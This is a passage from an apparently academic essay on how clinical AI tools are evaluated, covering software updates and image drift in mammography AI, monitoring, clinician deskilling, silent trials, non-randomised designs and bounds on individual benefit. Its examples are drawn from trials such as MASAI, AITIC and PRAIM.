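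Local testing, for example through silent deployment, avoids the problem more directly. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a comparison of several eye-screening products in India before their adoption. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificity from 14.25% to 96.01%. The product with the best overall accuracy missed almost a third of cases. A health service could not have predicted these results from an American regulator's benchmark of 85% sensitivity for another product.

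A local test is more practical when the disease is common. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs around 370 sepsis cases. At Michigan's rates, it would collect them in about five weeks. To estimate a sensitivity of 75% with the same precision, a breast screening programme would need about 290 cancers. It would have to screen some 36,000 women and then wait for the interval cancers to appear. Testing on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes are already known would be much faster.

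A small clinic may have neither the patients nor the archive to test a model locally, and even a large one will have few cases in unusual groups. Knowing what the model relies on would be most valuable here, because the clinic could check whether its equipment and patients resemble those in the trial in the ways that affect the model. A clinic without that knowledge could pool its cases with those of others that use the same scanner and software.

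## How long trial evidence lasts

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients cannot rely on the result indefinitely. The developer may update the model, the images it receives may change, or clinicians may start to work differently because they use it. The product keeps the same name, so staff may not notice that the test involved a different version or different conditions.

### The version in the trial and the version on sale

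The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, which has since reached version 2.1. The trial dates in the table come from Gommers and colleagues. The clearance dates come from the FDA's clearance letter (2024), the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) and Innolitics, which summarises FDA files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The first women join MASAI |
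| August 2022 | The FDA clears version 1.7.2 |
| December 2022 | The last women join MASAI |
| November 2024 | The FDA clears version 2.1.0 |
| January 2026 | The Lancet publishes MASAI's interval cancer results |
| August 2026 | The FDA grants version 2.1.0 another clearance |

The main result appeared almost five years after the trial began and 14 months after the FDA cleared the newer version. Much of this delay is unavoidable, because investigators have to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. ScreenPoint Medical credited the result to "Transpara Detection", a product name without a version number. Even a version number may not identify a product exactly. The clearance of August 2026 came through a route for changes to a company's existing device, but the version number is the same as in 2024.

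Version 2.1 has a modified network architecture and was trained on images from more clinics and makes of machine, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The new version can also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. In the company's tests, which the FDA published, this comparison raised sensitivity on standard mammograms from 78.9% to 82.7% at a specificity of 97%. It cannot help women at their first screen, who have no earlier images.

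### What a new version inherits

MASAI measured the combined effect of AI software and the way radiologists used it, and an update replaces only the software. The trial still provides evidence about the rest, such as how well Swedish radiologists read low-scoring mammograms alone and how readily they reject false alarms. If the new scores are at least as informative as the old ones, and radiologists respond to them in the same way, the new version should help at least as much. Investigators can compare how informative the scores are in a bridging study, which runs both versions on the same stored images.

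The Norwegian study compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018. The AUC for cancers found at screening or in the next two years rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Version 2.1 would have given 642 more examinations a score of 10, the score that triggered a second reading in MASAI. The number of screen-detected cancers left to a single radiologist would have fallen from 95 to 48. This looks like a real advantage, because 23 of the 58 cancers that moved up to a score of 10 had been passed as normal by one of the two Norwegian radiologists, so a second reader would have mattered.

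The update also lowered some scores. Eleven screen-detected cancers dropped below 10, and of the 200 interval cancers, 24 fell out of the top category and 23 entered it. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss these changes.

Stored images cannot show whether the new version leads radiologists to find more cancers, which was one of the main effects of AI in MASAI. The known outcomes in Norway come from double reading without AI. If version 2.1 highlighted a tumour that both radiologists had missed and that caused no symptoms for two years, the study would count it as a false alarm.

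Stored images also cannot show how radiologists would react to the new scores. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 31.4% of the women whom Norwegian radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2% with the old version, so it agrees with mistaken recalls more often. A lower score might have reassured a radiologist who was about to recall one of these women, but a radiologist using version 2.1 would more often see a 10.

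Developers often compare a new version only with the one before it. Innolitics reports that version 1.5.0 had no new clinical study and relied on an earlier study of radiologists using version 1.3.0. ScreenPoint tested version 1.7.2 for non-inferiority to its predecessor on 10,690 stored examinations. If each update can lower sensitivity by up to 2 percentage points and still pass, five updates could lower it by 10. Such a decline does not seem to have happened with version 2.1.0, which outperformed 1.7.2 on 10,207 stored examinations. Still, it would be safer to compare each new version with the version used in the trial, as the Norwegian study did.

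A permanent test set makes such comparisons quick. In *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, Taib and colleagues ran two versions of another product, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 difficult cases from PERFORMS, the scheme that tests British mammogram readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. A set of this size could reveal a serious fault in an update within days, but it could miss a small loss of sensitivity or one confined to an unusual kind of cancer.

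### Rules for updates

In the United States, a company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise future changes in advance. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the agency issued its final recommendations on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

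- a description of each planned change, including whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria fixed in advance, and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The device must keep its intended use, and the company cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the tests. The FDA listing for Transpara's August 2026 clearance records no authorised plan.

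In Europe, the body that certified a medical device generally has to approve significant changes to it. The EU's AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial. The Act came into force in August 2024, but in late 2026 its requirements for AI in medical devices did not yet apply. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

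Neither system normally requires a new randomised trial for an update, so the criteria in a company's plan matter a great deal. If the only criterion is accuracy on stored images, a company could follow its plan and still release an update that changes the effect on patients. For a product used as in MASAI, the plan could also limit how much an update changes the share of examinations that get a second reader.

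### When the images change

Drift, a change over time in patients, equipment or practice, can alter how a model performs even if the model stays the same. For example, a program called Mia was tested on 55,916 stored examinations from Aberdeen's breast screening service, taken between 2016 and 2019. At its usual threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. A threshold tuned to Aberdeen's images reduced Mia's monthly recall rate to between 8% and 13%, but the rate was between 24% and 39% on images taken after the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines.

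The radiologists who did the first reading of these images recalled about as many women after the upgrade as before, so they had no reason to suspect an important change. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women overall and flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

A sudden rise in recalls is at least easy to notice. In a programme that works like MASAI, an upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because fewer women would get a second reader and the programme would seem to be saving even more work.

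The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested three models for diagnosing breast lesions, using ultrasound images from the original and updated versions of a scanner's software. With the update, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for the third.

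These problems are probably common. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when investigators ran it silently on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 UK machines and found that image processing, radiation dose and software versions varied between machines, and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how much these differences affect AI.

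Images can also fail to reach the model. In a later study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never went to the AI because an old computer system logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity.

### How monitoring works

A control chart is a simple way to detect drift. The hospital plots a rate, such as the share of mammograms the software flags, and investigates when it crosses limits set in advance. If the normal rate is p and each point on the chart covers n mammograms, the usual limits are

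p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the software normally flags 10% of a hospital's 1,000 monthly mammograms. The limits are then 7.2% and 12.8%, and chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 30 years. A jump to 24%, the lowest monthly rate in Aberdeen after the upgrade, would set off the alarm in the first month. A rise from 10% to 11% would take nearly three years to detect on average, although charts that add up small deviations from month to month can detect it sooner.

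An alarm does not show what caused it, but the hospital could narrow it down by also running the software on the same stored mammograms every month. If those scores stay the same, the model has not changed, so the cause must be the new images or the patients.

The flagging rate can also stay at 10% while the software flags the wrong women. To detect this, the hospital needs to know who had cancer. It learns within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, but may have to wait two years to learn about a woman it did not recall.

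Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and normally has 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, the rate in MASAI's AI arm. It would expect about 78 interval cancers a year, and the upper limit on its chart would be about 104. If the true rate rose by 20%, the increase MASAI was designed to rule out, the expected number would be 93, and the chart would have only about a one in seven chance of raising an alarm for that year's women. The count would not be complete until three years after the first of them attended, and by then the developer might have replaced the software. Routine monitoring by a single programme is therefore a poor substitute for the trial's main comparison, and programmes using the same version would do better to pool their counts.

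Many hospitals could not draw this second chart. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* lists one barrier to checking for drift as a shortage of databases that link AI outputs to patients' outcomes. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises British departments to put a named person in charge of monitoring and to share their audit methods.

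### When clinicians lose practice

Clinicians who use software every day may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, then turned it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after, also without it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

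The adenoma detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss was mainly in detecting less dangerous growths.

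The comparison was retrospective, and no group of endoscopists worked without the software throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software's introduction, and that the extra work might have made endoscopists less thorough. The increase was probably larger, because the second figure excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the software, a change that could be easier to reverse.

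A Norwegian trial with different endoscopists and a different product found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

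| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After its removal | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The result for inexperienced endoscopists is hard to interpret because they were still learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed.

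For the experienced group, the interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. It narrowly excludes an effect as large as the Polish odds ratio of 0.69, but the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian measure does not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which an inattentive endoscopist is most likely to miss, so both results could be correct. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but nobody has established it yet.

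### A weaker control arm

If clinicians do lose skill, later trials will overstate what the software adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using the software and in 32% with it. After a year of regular use, they still find them in 32% with it but in only 22% without it. A trial at that point would measure a gain of 10 percentage points, although adopting the software had raised detection by only 4. The trial would correctly show that switching the software off now would harm patients, but not how much they had benefited from the hospital adopting it.

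This bias is the opposite of the one that worries Genin and Grote, which comes from competitive effort in control arms. It could affect ACCEPT, because the endoscopists who see its control patients in Poland use the software on other days. A weaker control arm also makes it easier for the software to pass a non-inferiority trial.

Investigators can avoid the problem by running trials before a tool is in routine use, or by including clinicians who have never used it. Fixed tests would help to measure the problem. British mammogram readers regularly take the PERFORMS tests, so if their unaided results declined after AI was introduced, that would be a sign that the control arm was performing worse than it had before.

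### Would knowing the features help?

The Covid-19 example from Ratti and Zuchowski, in which a model becomes less accurate as the symptoms of the disease change, suggests that knowing which features a model uses would help hospitals anticipate such failures. In Aberdeen, someone who knew that Mia's scores depended on a property of the image that the upgrade altered could have asked for a new threshold beforehand. A hospital could get the same protection by retesting the software after every change to its machines, but hospitals change many things, and knowing the features would help them decide which changes justify a test. This knowledge would be most valuable where the harm would show up only in interval cancers, which are slow to monitor.

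Understanding how a model scores images would also help hospitals assess updates. The Norwegian study found no obvious reason why more cancers scored 10 with version 2.1, though the new version may be better at recognising asymmetries between the breasts. If developers knew why 11 screen-detected cancers had dropped out of the top category, a hospital could judge whether its own patients were likely to have similar cancers.

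Knowing the features would be less useful for telling whether clinicians are losing skill, because that depends on how they respond to the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that explainable AI might reduce this risk, but their study did not test it.

Such knowledge can also go out of date. A retrained network may rely on different features than the old one did, so developers would have to repeat the analysis for each new version, just as they repeat the tests on stored images.

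## Evidence without randomisation

Most clinical AI products will probably never go through a randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 American devices to a registered trial. Testing each of the other 1,323 in a trial with 10,000 patients would require more than 13 million people. Trials are also expensive, and developers often release a new version before a long trial ends. Some outcomes are so rare that even a large trial would miss an effect on them. Hospitals therefore have to judge most products on other kinds of study.

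### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the model runs on the hospital's live data, but clinicians do not see its outputs. Before starting, the investigators should fix the model's version and threshold and decide which results would make them stop, such as more flagged patients than the hospital could handle. They store the model's scores until they know each patient's diagnosis, then compare the two and decide whether to repair the model, abandon it or let clinicians see its outputs in a further study.

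A silent trial, which runs a model on live patients without letting its output influence their care, can expose serious faults before they affect anyone. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, on live patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

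The silent deployment of Google's mammography system in London in 2023 began with a threshold that developers had chosen using images from 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, at this threshold, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A new threshold lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human rate of 4.7% at both services. The system ranked breasts by risk as well as it had on the older images, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. The team also learned that the national screening software required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not provide.

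The first 3,678 examinations were enough to estimate the AI's recall rate to within about one percentage point. Sensitivity was much harder to estimate because the whole deployment included only 73 cancers. Even if the AI had flagged 90% of them, the margin of error would have been about 7 points. The 73 also included only cancers that the human readers had found. If the AI flagged a woman whose cancer both readers had missed, that counted as a false alarm, because nobody had recalled her.

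Longer follow-up would identify some of these women, but it would not show whether the AI improves care. Every patient in a silent deployment receives usual care, so investigators observe only Y₀, the outcome without the AI, and never Y₁, the outcome with it. They cannot tell whether a radiologist would have believed a hidden score. For the same reason, *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent deployment cannot directly establish that a tool reduces pathologists' workload. Hiding the outputs does give a cleaner measure of accuracy, because clinicians cannot act on a prediction and so change whether it comes true.

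Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials vary widely in their methods and measures and lack clear guidelines. A developer's statement that a product has passed a silent trial therefore means little without the details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no evidence stronger than a silent trial for two eye-screening systems, SELENA+ and Medios AI.

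### Paired reading in Córdoba

In a paired study, investigators apply two strategies to each patient's examination and act on the results of both. The AITIC trial did this for 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast, and the rest had ordinary digital mammograms.

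Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The AI strategy used Transpara version 1.7 and, unlike MASAI, classed examinations scoring from 1 to 7 as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts.

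| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%), but it also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). In absolute terms, it found 30 more cancers and recalled roughly 220 more women. Both increases came from the ordinary mammograms, while detection and recall hardly changed with tomosynthesis. The whole interval for recall lies above the 5% non-inferiority margin, although Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recall was non-inferior.

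ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 54 cancers missed without the AI to 11 missed with it. The 11 include only cancers in examinations that no radiologist read under the AI strategy. Radiologists using the software, Transpara, also missed 13 cancers that the standard strategy caught, so the fair comparison is 54 to 24. The company adds that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers using Transpara without a radiologist.

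AITIC also helps estimate how many cancers the single readers in MASAI missed. In MASAI's safety analysis, those readers found 0.20 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring mammograms. In Córdoba, two radiologists read each low-scoring examination without the software. They found 2 cancers in about 10,800 ordinary mammograms (0.19 per 1,000), so there is no sign that the single readers in Sweden missed many that a pair would have caught, though two cases are too few to be sure. The other 9 cancers were among about 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations, so a low score may be less reassuring with that technique.

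### What pairing gains and loses

Pairing makes a comparison much more precise, because differences between women cannot affect it. The 174 cancers that both strategies found cancel out, leaving only the 54 and the 24 that just one strategy found. The standard error of the difference is about √(54 + 24), or 9 cancers, so a difference of 30 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With two separate groups of 31,301 women and the same totals, the standard error would be about √(198 + 228), or 21, and the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.15). A trial with separate groups would need about 340,000 women to match AITIC's precision.

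With this design, investigators cannot compare the women's later outcomes under the two strategies. A woman could be recalled if either strategy flagged her examination, so a cancer that only the AI strategy found would be treated before it could surface as an interval cancer after standard reading. Both strategies missed any interval cancer that does appear. The 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found might have surfaced within two years, at the next screen or never, and treatment makes it impossible to know which. This matters because the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10.1% more invasive ones, which raises the same worry about overdiagnosis as in MASAI.

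The women in AITIC were also safer than they would be in a programme that adopted the AI strategy, because two radiologists still read every examination that the software had excluded. The trial does not show how well staff in such a programme would notice if the software began to fail.

### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which observed AI in routine use. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could use either their usual viewer or one with the AI program Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara to submit the report.

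Vara tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

The investigators had not foreseen how radiologists would choose between the viewers. The list of examinations already showed the normal tag, and some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. The old viewer let them enlarge all four images together, which Vara could not do at first, and made it easier to share notes with colleagues who did not use Vara. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group. At the cancer rates in the study, this difference alone would have made a useless program appear to reduce detection by about 13%.

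Eisemann and colleagues therefore changed their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated a propensity score e, the probability that it would end up in the AI group given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They gave each AI examination a weight of 1 − e and each control examination a weight of e. If a pair of radiologists used Vara for 90 of 100 normal-tagged examinations, e is 0.9. The 90 AI examinations have a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 control examinations have a total weight of 10 × 0.9 = 9. Examinations read by radiologists who always or never used Vara get almost no weight, because they provide no comparison.

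The adjustment had a large effect. The first two rows of the table below follow from the study's published counts, and the third is its main result.

| Comparison of the AI group with the control group | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 8% more | 16% more |
| Adjusted for the tag only | 23% more | 28% more |
| Weighted for the tag and the radiologists | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8%) | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

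The finding on detection is fairly robust, since the AI group has the higher detection rate in all three rows. The finding on recall depends almost entirely on the adjustment for radiologists. That adjustment is reasonable, because the radiologists who used Vara most seem to have recalled more women even without it, but a small error in the adjustment could easily hide a modest increase in recalls.

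The investigators also repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention in place of the AI, keeping their model's assumptions. The difference was 0.8%, close to zero as expected if the method works, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. They conclude that no confounding remained, which is too strong. A test that keeps the model's assumptions cannot detect a reason for choosing Vara that the model leaves out. For instance, radiologists might have switched viewers for the most worrying of the untagged examinations, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

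PRAIM's advantage over MASAI is its breadth. It covered mammography machines from five makers, did not exclude inexperienced radiologists, and continued through ten software updates. Its result is therefore less likely to depend on one site or machine, but it averages over several software versions. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with a confidence interval that includes no change, while detection of in situ cancer rose by 67.6%. PRAIM left interval cancers for later follow-up.

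### Emulating a trial from records

Investigators can sometimes study a tool after the fact through target trial emulation, which uses hospital records to imitate the trial they would have liked to run. They first write a protocol for that trial, specifying eligibility, the strategies to compare, the start of follow-up, the outcomes and the analysis, and then follow it as closely as the records allow. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* adds that the protocol for an AI tool must also define the action that an alert triggers, such as moving the patient to intensive care.

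Specifying when follow-up starts prevents a common error. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have an alert, and 40 die within two hours, before anyone has responded. Doctors then respond to half of the remaining 960, but the response has no effect, and 10% of each half die later. Among patients whose doctors responded, 48 of 480 die, or 10%. The others include the 40 early deaths, so 88 of 520 die, or 17%. An analyst who simply compared these rates would conclude that responding to alerts prevents about two-fifths of deaths. In an emulation, follow-up could start two hours after the alert and include only patients still alive, which would remove the difference.

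A careful protocol does not replace random assignment, because doctors may respond to the patients who look most ill, and the records may not show how ill those patients looked. Investigators have checked target trial emulation against actual trials, but *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* found that 99 of 106 such comparisons concerned drugs. Records usually show whether a patient had a prescription, but they are less likely to show whether a doctor saw an alert and believed it.

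A hospital that begins with a silent deployment can do better, because it has stored scores that doctors never saw. Investigators can compare patients who scored above the threshold before the hospital made the alerts visible with those who did so afterwards. Both groups include patients whose doctors would have ignored the alert. The main remaining problem is that other things may have changed between the two periods.

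### Staggered roll-out

Hospitals that start using a tool at different times can help with this problem, because those still waiting show what would have changed anyway. Suppose deaths among high-scoring patients fall from 12% to 9% at a hospital that switches on its alerts, and from 12.5% to 10.5% over the same months at one that still hides them. The estimated effect is

(9 − 12) − (10.5 − 12.5) = −1 percentage point

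instead of the 3-point fall that the first hospital would have seen by itself. The calculation assumes that deaths would have changed by the same amount at both hospitals without the alerts. This is doubtful if the hospitals that volunteer first are also improving their care in other ways. A health service can avoid that bias by drawing lots for the order, which turns the roll-out into a randomised design called a stepped-wedge trial. Few services can install software everywhere on the same day, so this need not delay adoption much. But with only a handful of hospitals, chance could still put the best ones first.

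A staged roll-out does not always provide a control group. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI mammography program introduced through a pilot at one centre, a wider pilot and then full use. After ordinary double reading, the program flagged examinations for further review, which found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The study compared this with double reading alone, not with centres still waiting for the program. Since an extra review can only add detections, this comparison could not have shown a fall in detection.

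### What each design can justify

| Design | Claim it can support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | The model is accurate on this hospital's patients | How clinicians would respond |
| Paired reading | One strategy finds more disease than the other | What happens to patients after recall |
| Observation or an emulated trial | Patients did better where clinicians used the tool, after adjustment | Unrecorded reasons for using it |
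| Staggered roll-out | Outcomes improved when sites adopted the tool | Other changes at the same sites |

In breast screening, studies with different designs all found that AI increased cancer detection. The increase was 29% in MASAI, 17.6% in PRAIM and 15.2% in AITIC. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds a Korean study of radiologists working alone, where detection rose 13.8%, and a Swedish paired study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, where it rose 4%. The paper advises against pooling the results because the studies addressed different questions. Since detection rose under every design, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the gain. MASAI still provides the only randomised comparison for interval cancers.

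### Should mechanisms count for more?

Under EBM+, evidence of mechanism is most useful when clinical studies leave another explanation open, as studies without randomisation usually do. In PRAIM, the relevant mechanism was the care pathway. The investigators discovered the selection problem partly through feedback sessions with radiologists. They could not have learned that radiologists wanted a better zoom by studying which features of a mammogram raised its score.

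PRAIM also recorded one way AI led to more detections. Safety-net alerts led radiologists to reconsider 204 cancers they had first judged unsuspicious. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the estimated gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues say they would have been missed. The normal tag may also have led radiologists to miss a few cancers, since they found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. Even so, the 204 cases make it harder to argue that the whole gain came from differences between the groups.

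If a product has only been through a silent deployment, nobody has observed a benefit, and the case for using it depends on what would happen after clinicians see the score. In screening for diabetic eye disease, clinics can refer everyone above the threshold to specialists, who have treatments that prevent sight loss, so good silent results could justify adopting the software if there are enough specialists. Such results would not justify adopting a general warning that a patient is getting worse, because doctors may not know how to respond. Bailey's alerts identified the right patients but made no difference to deaths, so for a tool of this kind a good silent result is mainly a reason to run a trial.

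Knowing what the model relies on would help most with the first step, from the image or record to an accurate score. A silent test with 73 cancers cannot rule out failures in small groups of patients, but an analysis of the model's features might show where to look for them. Still, a plausible mechanism should not make up for a weak study. Under the minimum rule of EBM+, a causal claim remains speculative if the correlation is speculative, even when the mechanism is established.

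## From an average effect to one patient's result

The studies described so far, randomised or not, compare groups of patients, but a clinician has to decide what to do for one patient. A hospital that adopts a tool relies on the claim that patients do better on average when clinicians use it. A clinician who believes a patient's score relies on the further claim that the score is correct for that patient.

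She can be justified in the first claim but not the second. In the German screening study, only about 8% of the examinations with the top score involved cancer. Sending all of them to a meeting of radiologists could still be a good policy, because a discussion takes little effort and a missed cancer can be fatal. But the score alone was not a good reason to believe that a particular woman had cancer, since that belief would have been false more than nine times in ten.

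Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average benefit does not show that every diagnostic claim made during the trial was warranted, because clinicians may have corrected some of the errors. They also discuss language models that summarise patients' records. A trial might show that such a model saves doctors time, but a summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" would still be wrong. They cite an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the summaries by GPT-4, an older model, contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low.

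### One flag at two clinics

How far a clinician should believe an output depends on how common the disease is among patients like hers. Suppose a flag has a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, the figures for AI-supported screening in MASAI. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities,

odds of cancer after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

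so the flag multiplies the odds by 0.805/0.015, or about 54. The table applies this to 10,000 women at screening, where 8 in 1,000 have cancer, and to 10,000 women at a clinic for people who have found a lump, where (in this invented example) 80 in 1,000 do.

| | Screening | Lump clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 800 |
| Flagged, with cancer | 64 | 644 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 149 | 138 |
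| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 30% | 82% |
| Share of unflagged women who have cancer | 0.16% | 1.7% |

A flag that is probably wrong at screening is probably right at the clinic. Not being flagged is also less reassuring at the clinic, where about one unflagged woman in 60 has cancer. In practice the sensitivity and specificity would probably differ too, since a tumour large enough to feel is easier to see.

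### Who was spared an interval cancer?

Gommers and colleagues report 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's control arm and 1.55 in the AI arm. The difference of 0.21 could easily be due to chance, but even if both rates were exact, it would be a net figure. The trial therefore does not show that AI spared 0.21 women per 1,000 an interval cancer and made no difference to anyone else.

Each woman belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen to her under each kind of screening. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) sorts patients the same way, by whether they would survive with and without a treatment.

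| Interval cancer without AI? | Interval cancer with AI? | Women per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a |
| Yes | No (spared by AI) | b |
| No | Yes (harmed by AI) | c |
| No | No | d |

Nobody can observe a woman's type, but randomisation lets each arm stand for the whole group, which gives the limits in five steps:

1. The control arm's interval cancers occur in the first two types, so a + b = 1.76.
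2. The AI arm's occur in the first and third, so a + c = 1.55.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b − c = 0.21.
4. Since c cannot be negative, b is at least 0.21.
5. Since a cannot be negative, b is at most 1.76 and c is at most 1.55.

So between 0.21 and 1.76 women per 1,000 were spared an interval cancer, and up to 1.55 per 1,000 had one that they would otherwise have avoided. Among the 53,043 women in the AI arm, that is 11 to 93 spared and up to 82 harmed. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. As *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) explains, even a randomised trial cannot identify the probability of benefit without strong assumptions that nobody can test.

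A woman in the AI arm who had an interval cancer might ask whether ordinary double reading would have caught it. The trial's figures are consistent with double reading catching all 82 of these cancers or none of them. Asking two radiologists to reread her mammogram without the software would give her a better answer.

Knowledge of the disease can also narrow the limits. The upper limits are reached only if no woman would have had an interval cancer under both kinds of screening, which is implausible because some tumours grow quickly and are invisible at the time of the mammogram. If at least half of the control arm's interval cancers were of this kind, a would be at least 0.88. At most 0.88 women per 1,000 would then have been spared and at most 0.67 harmed.

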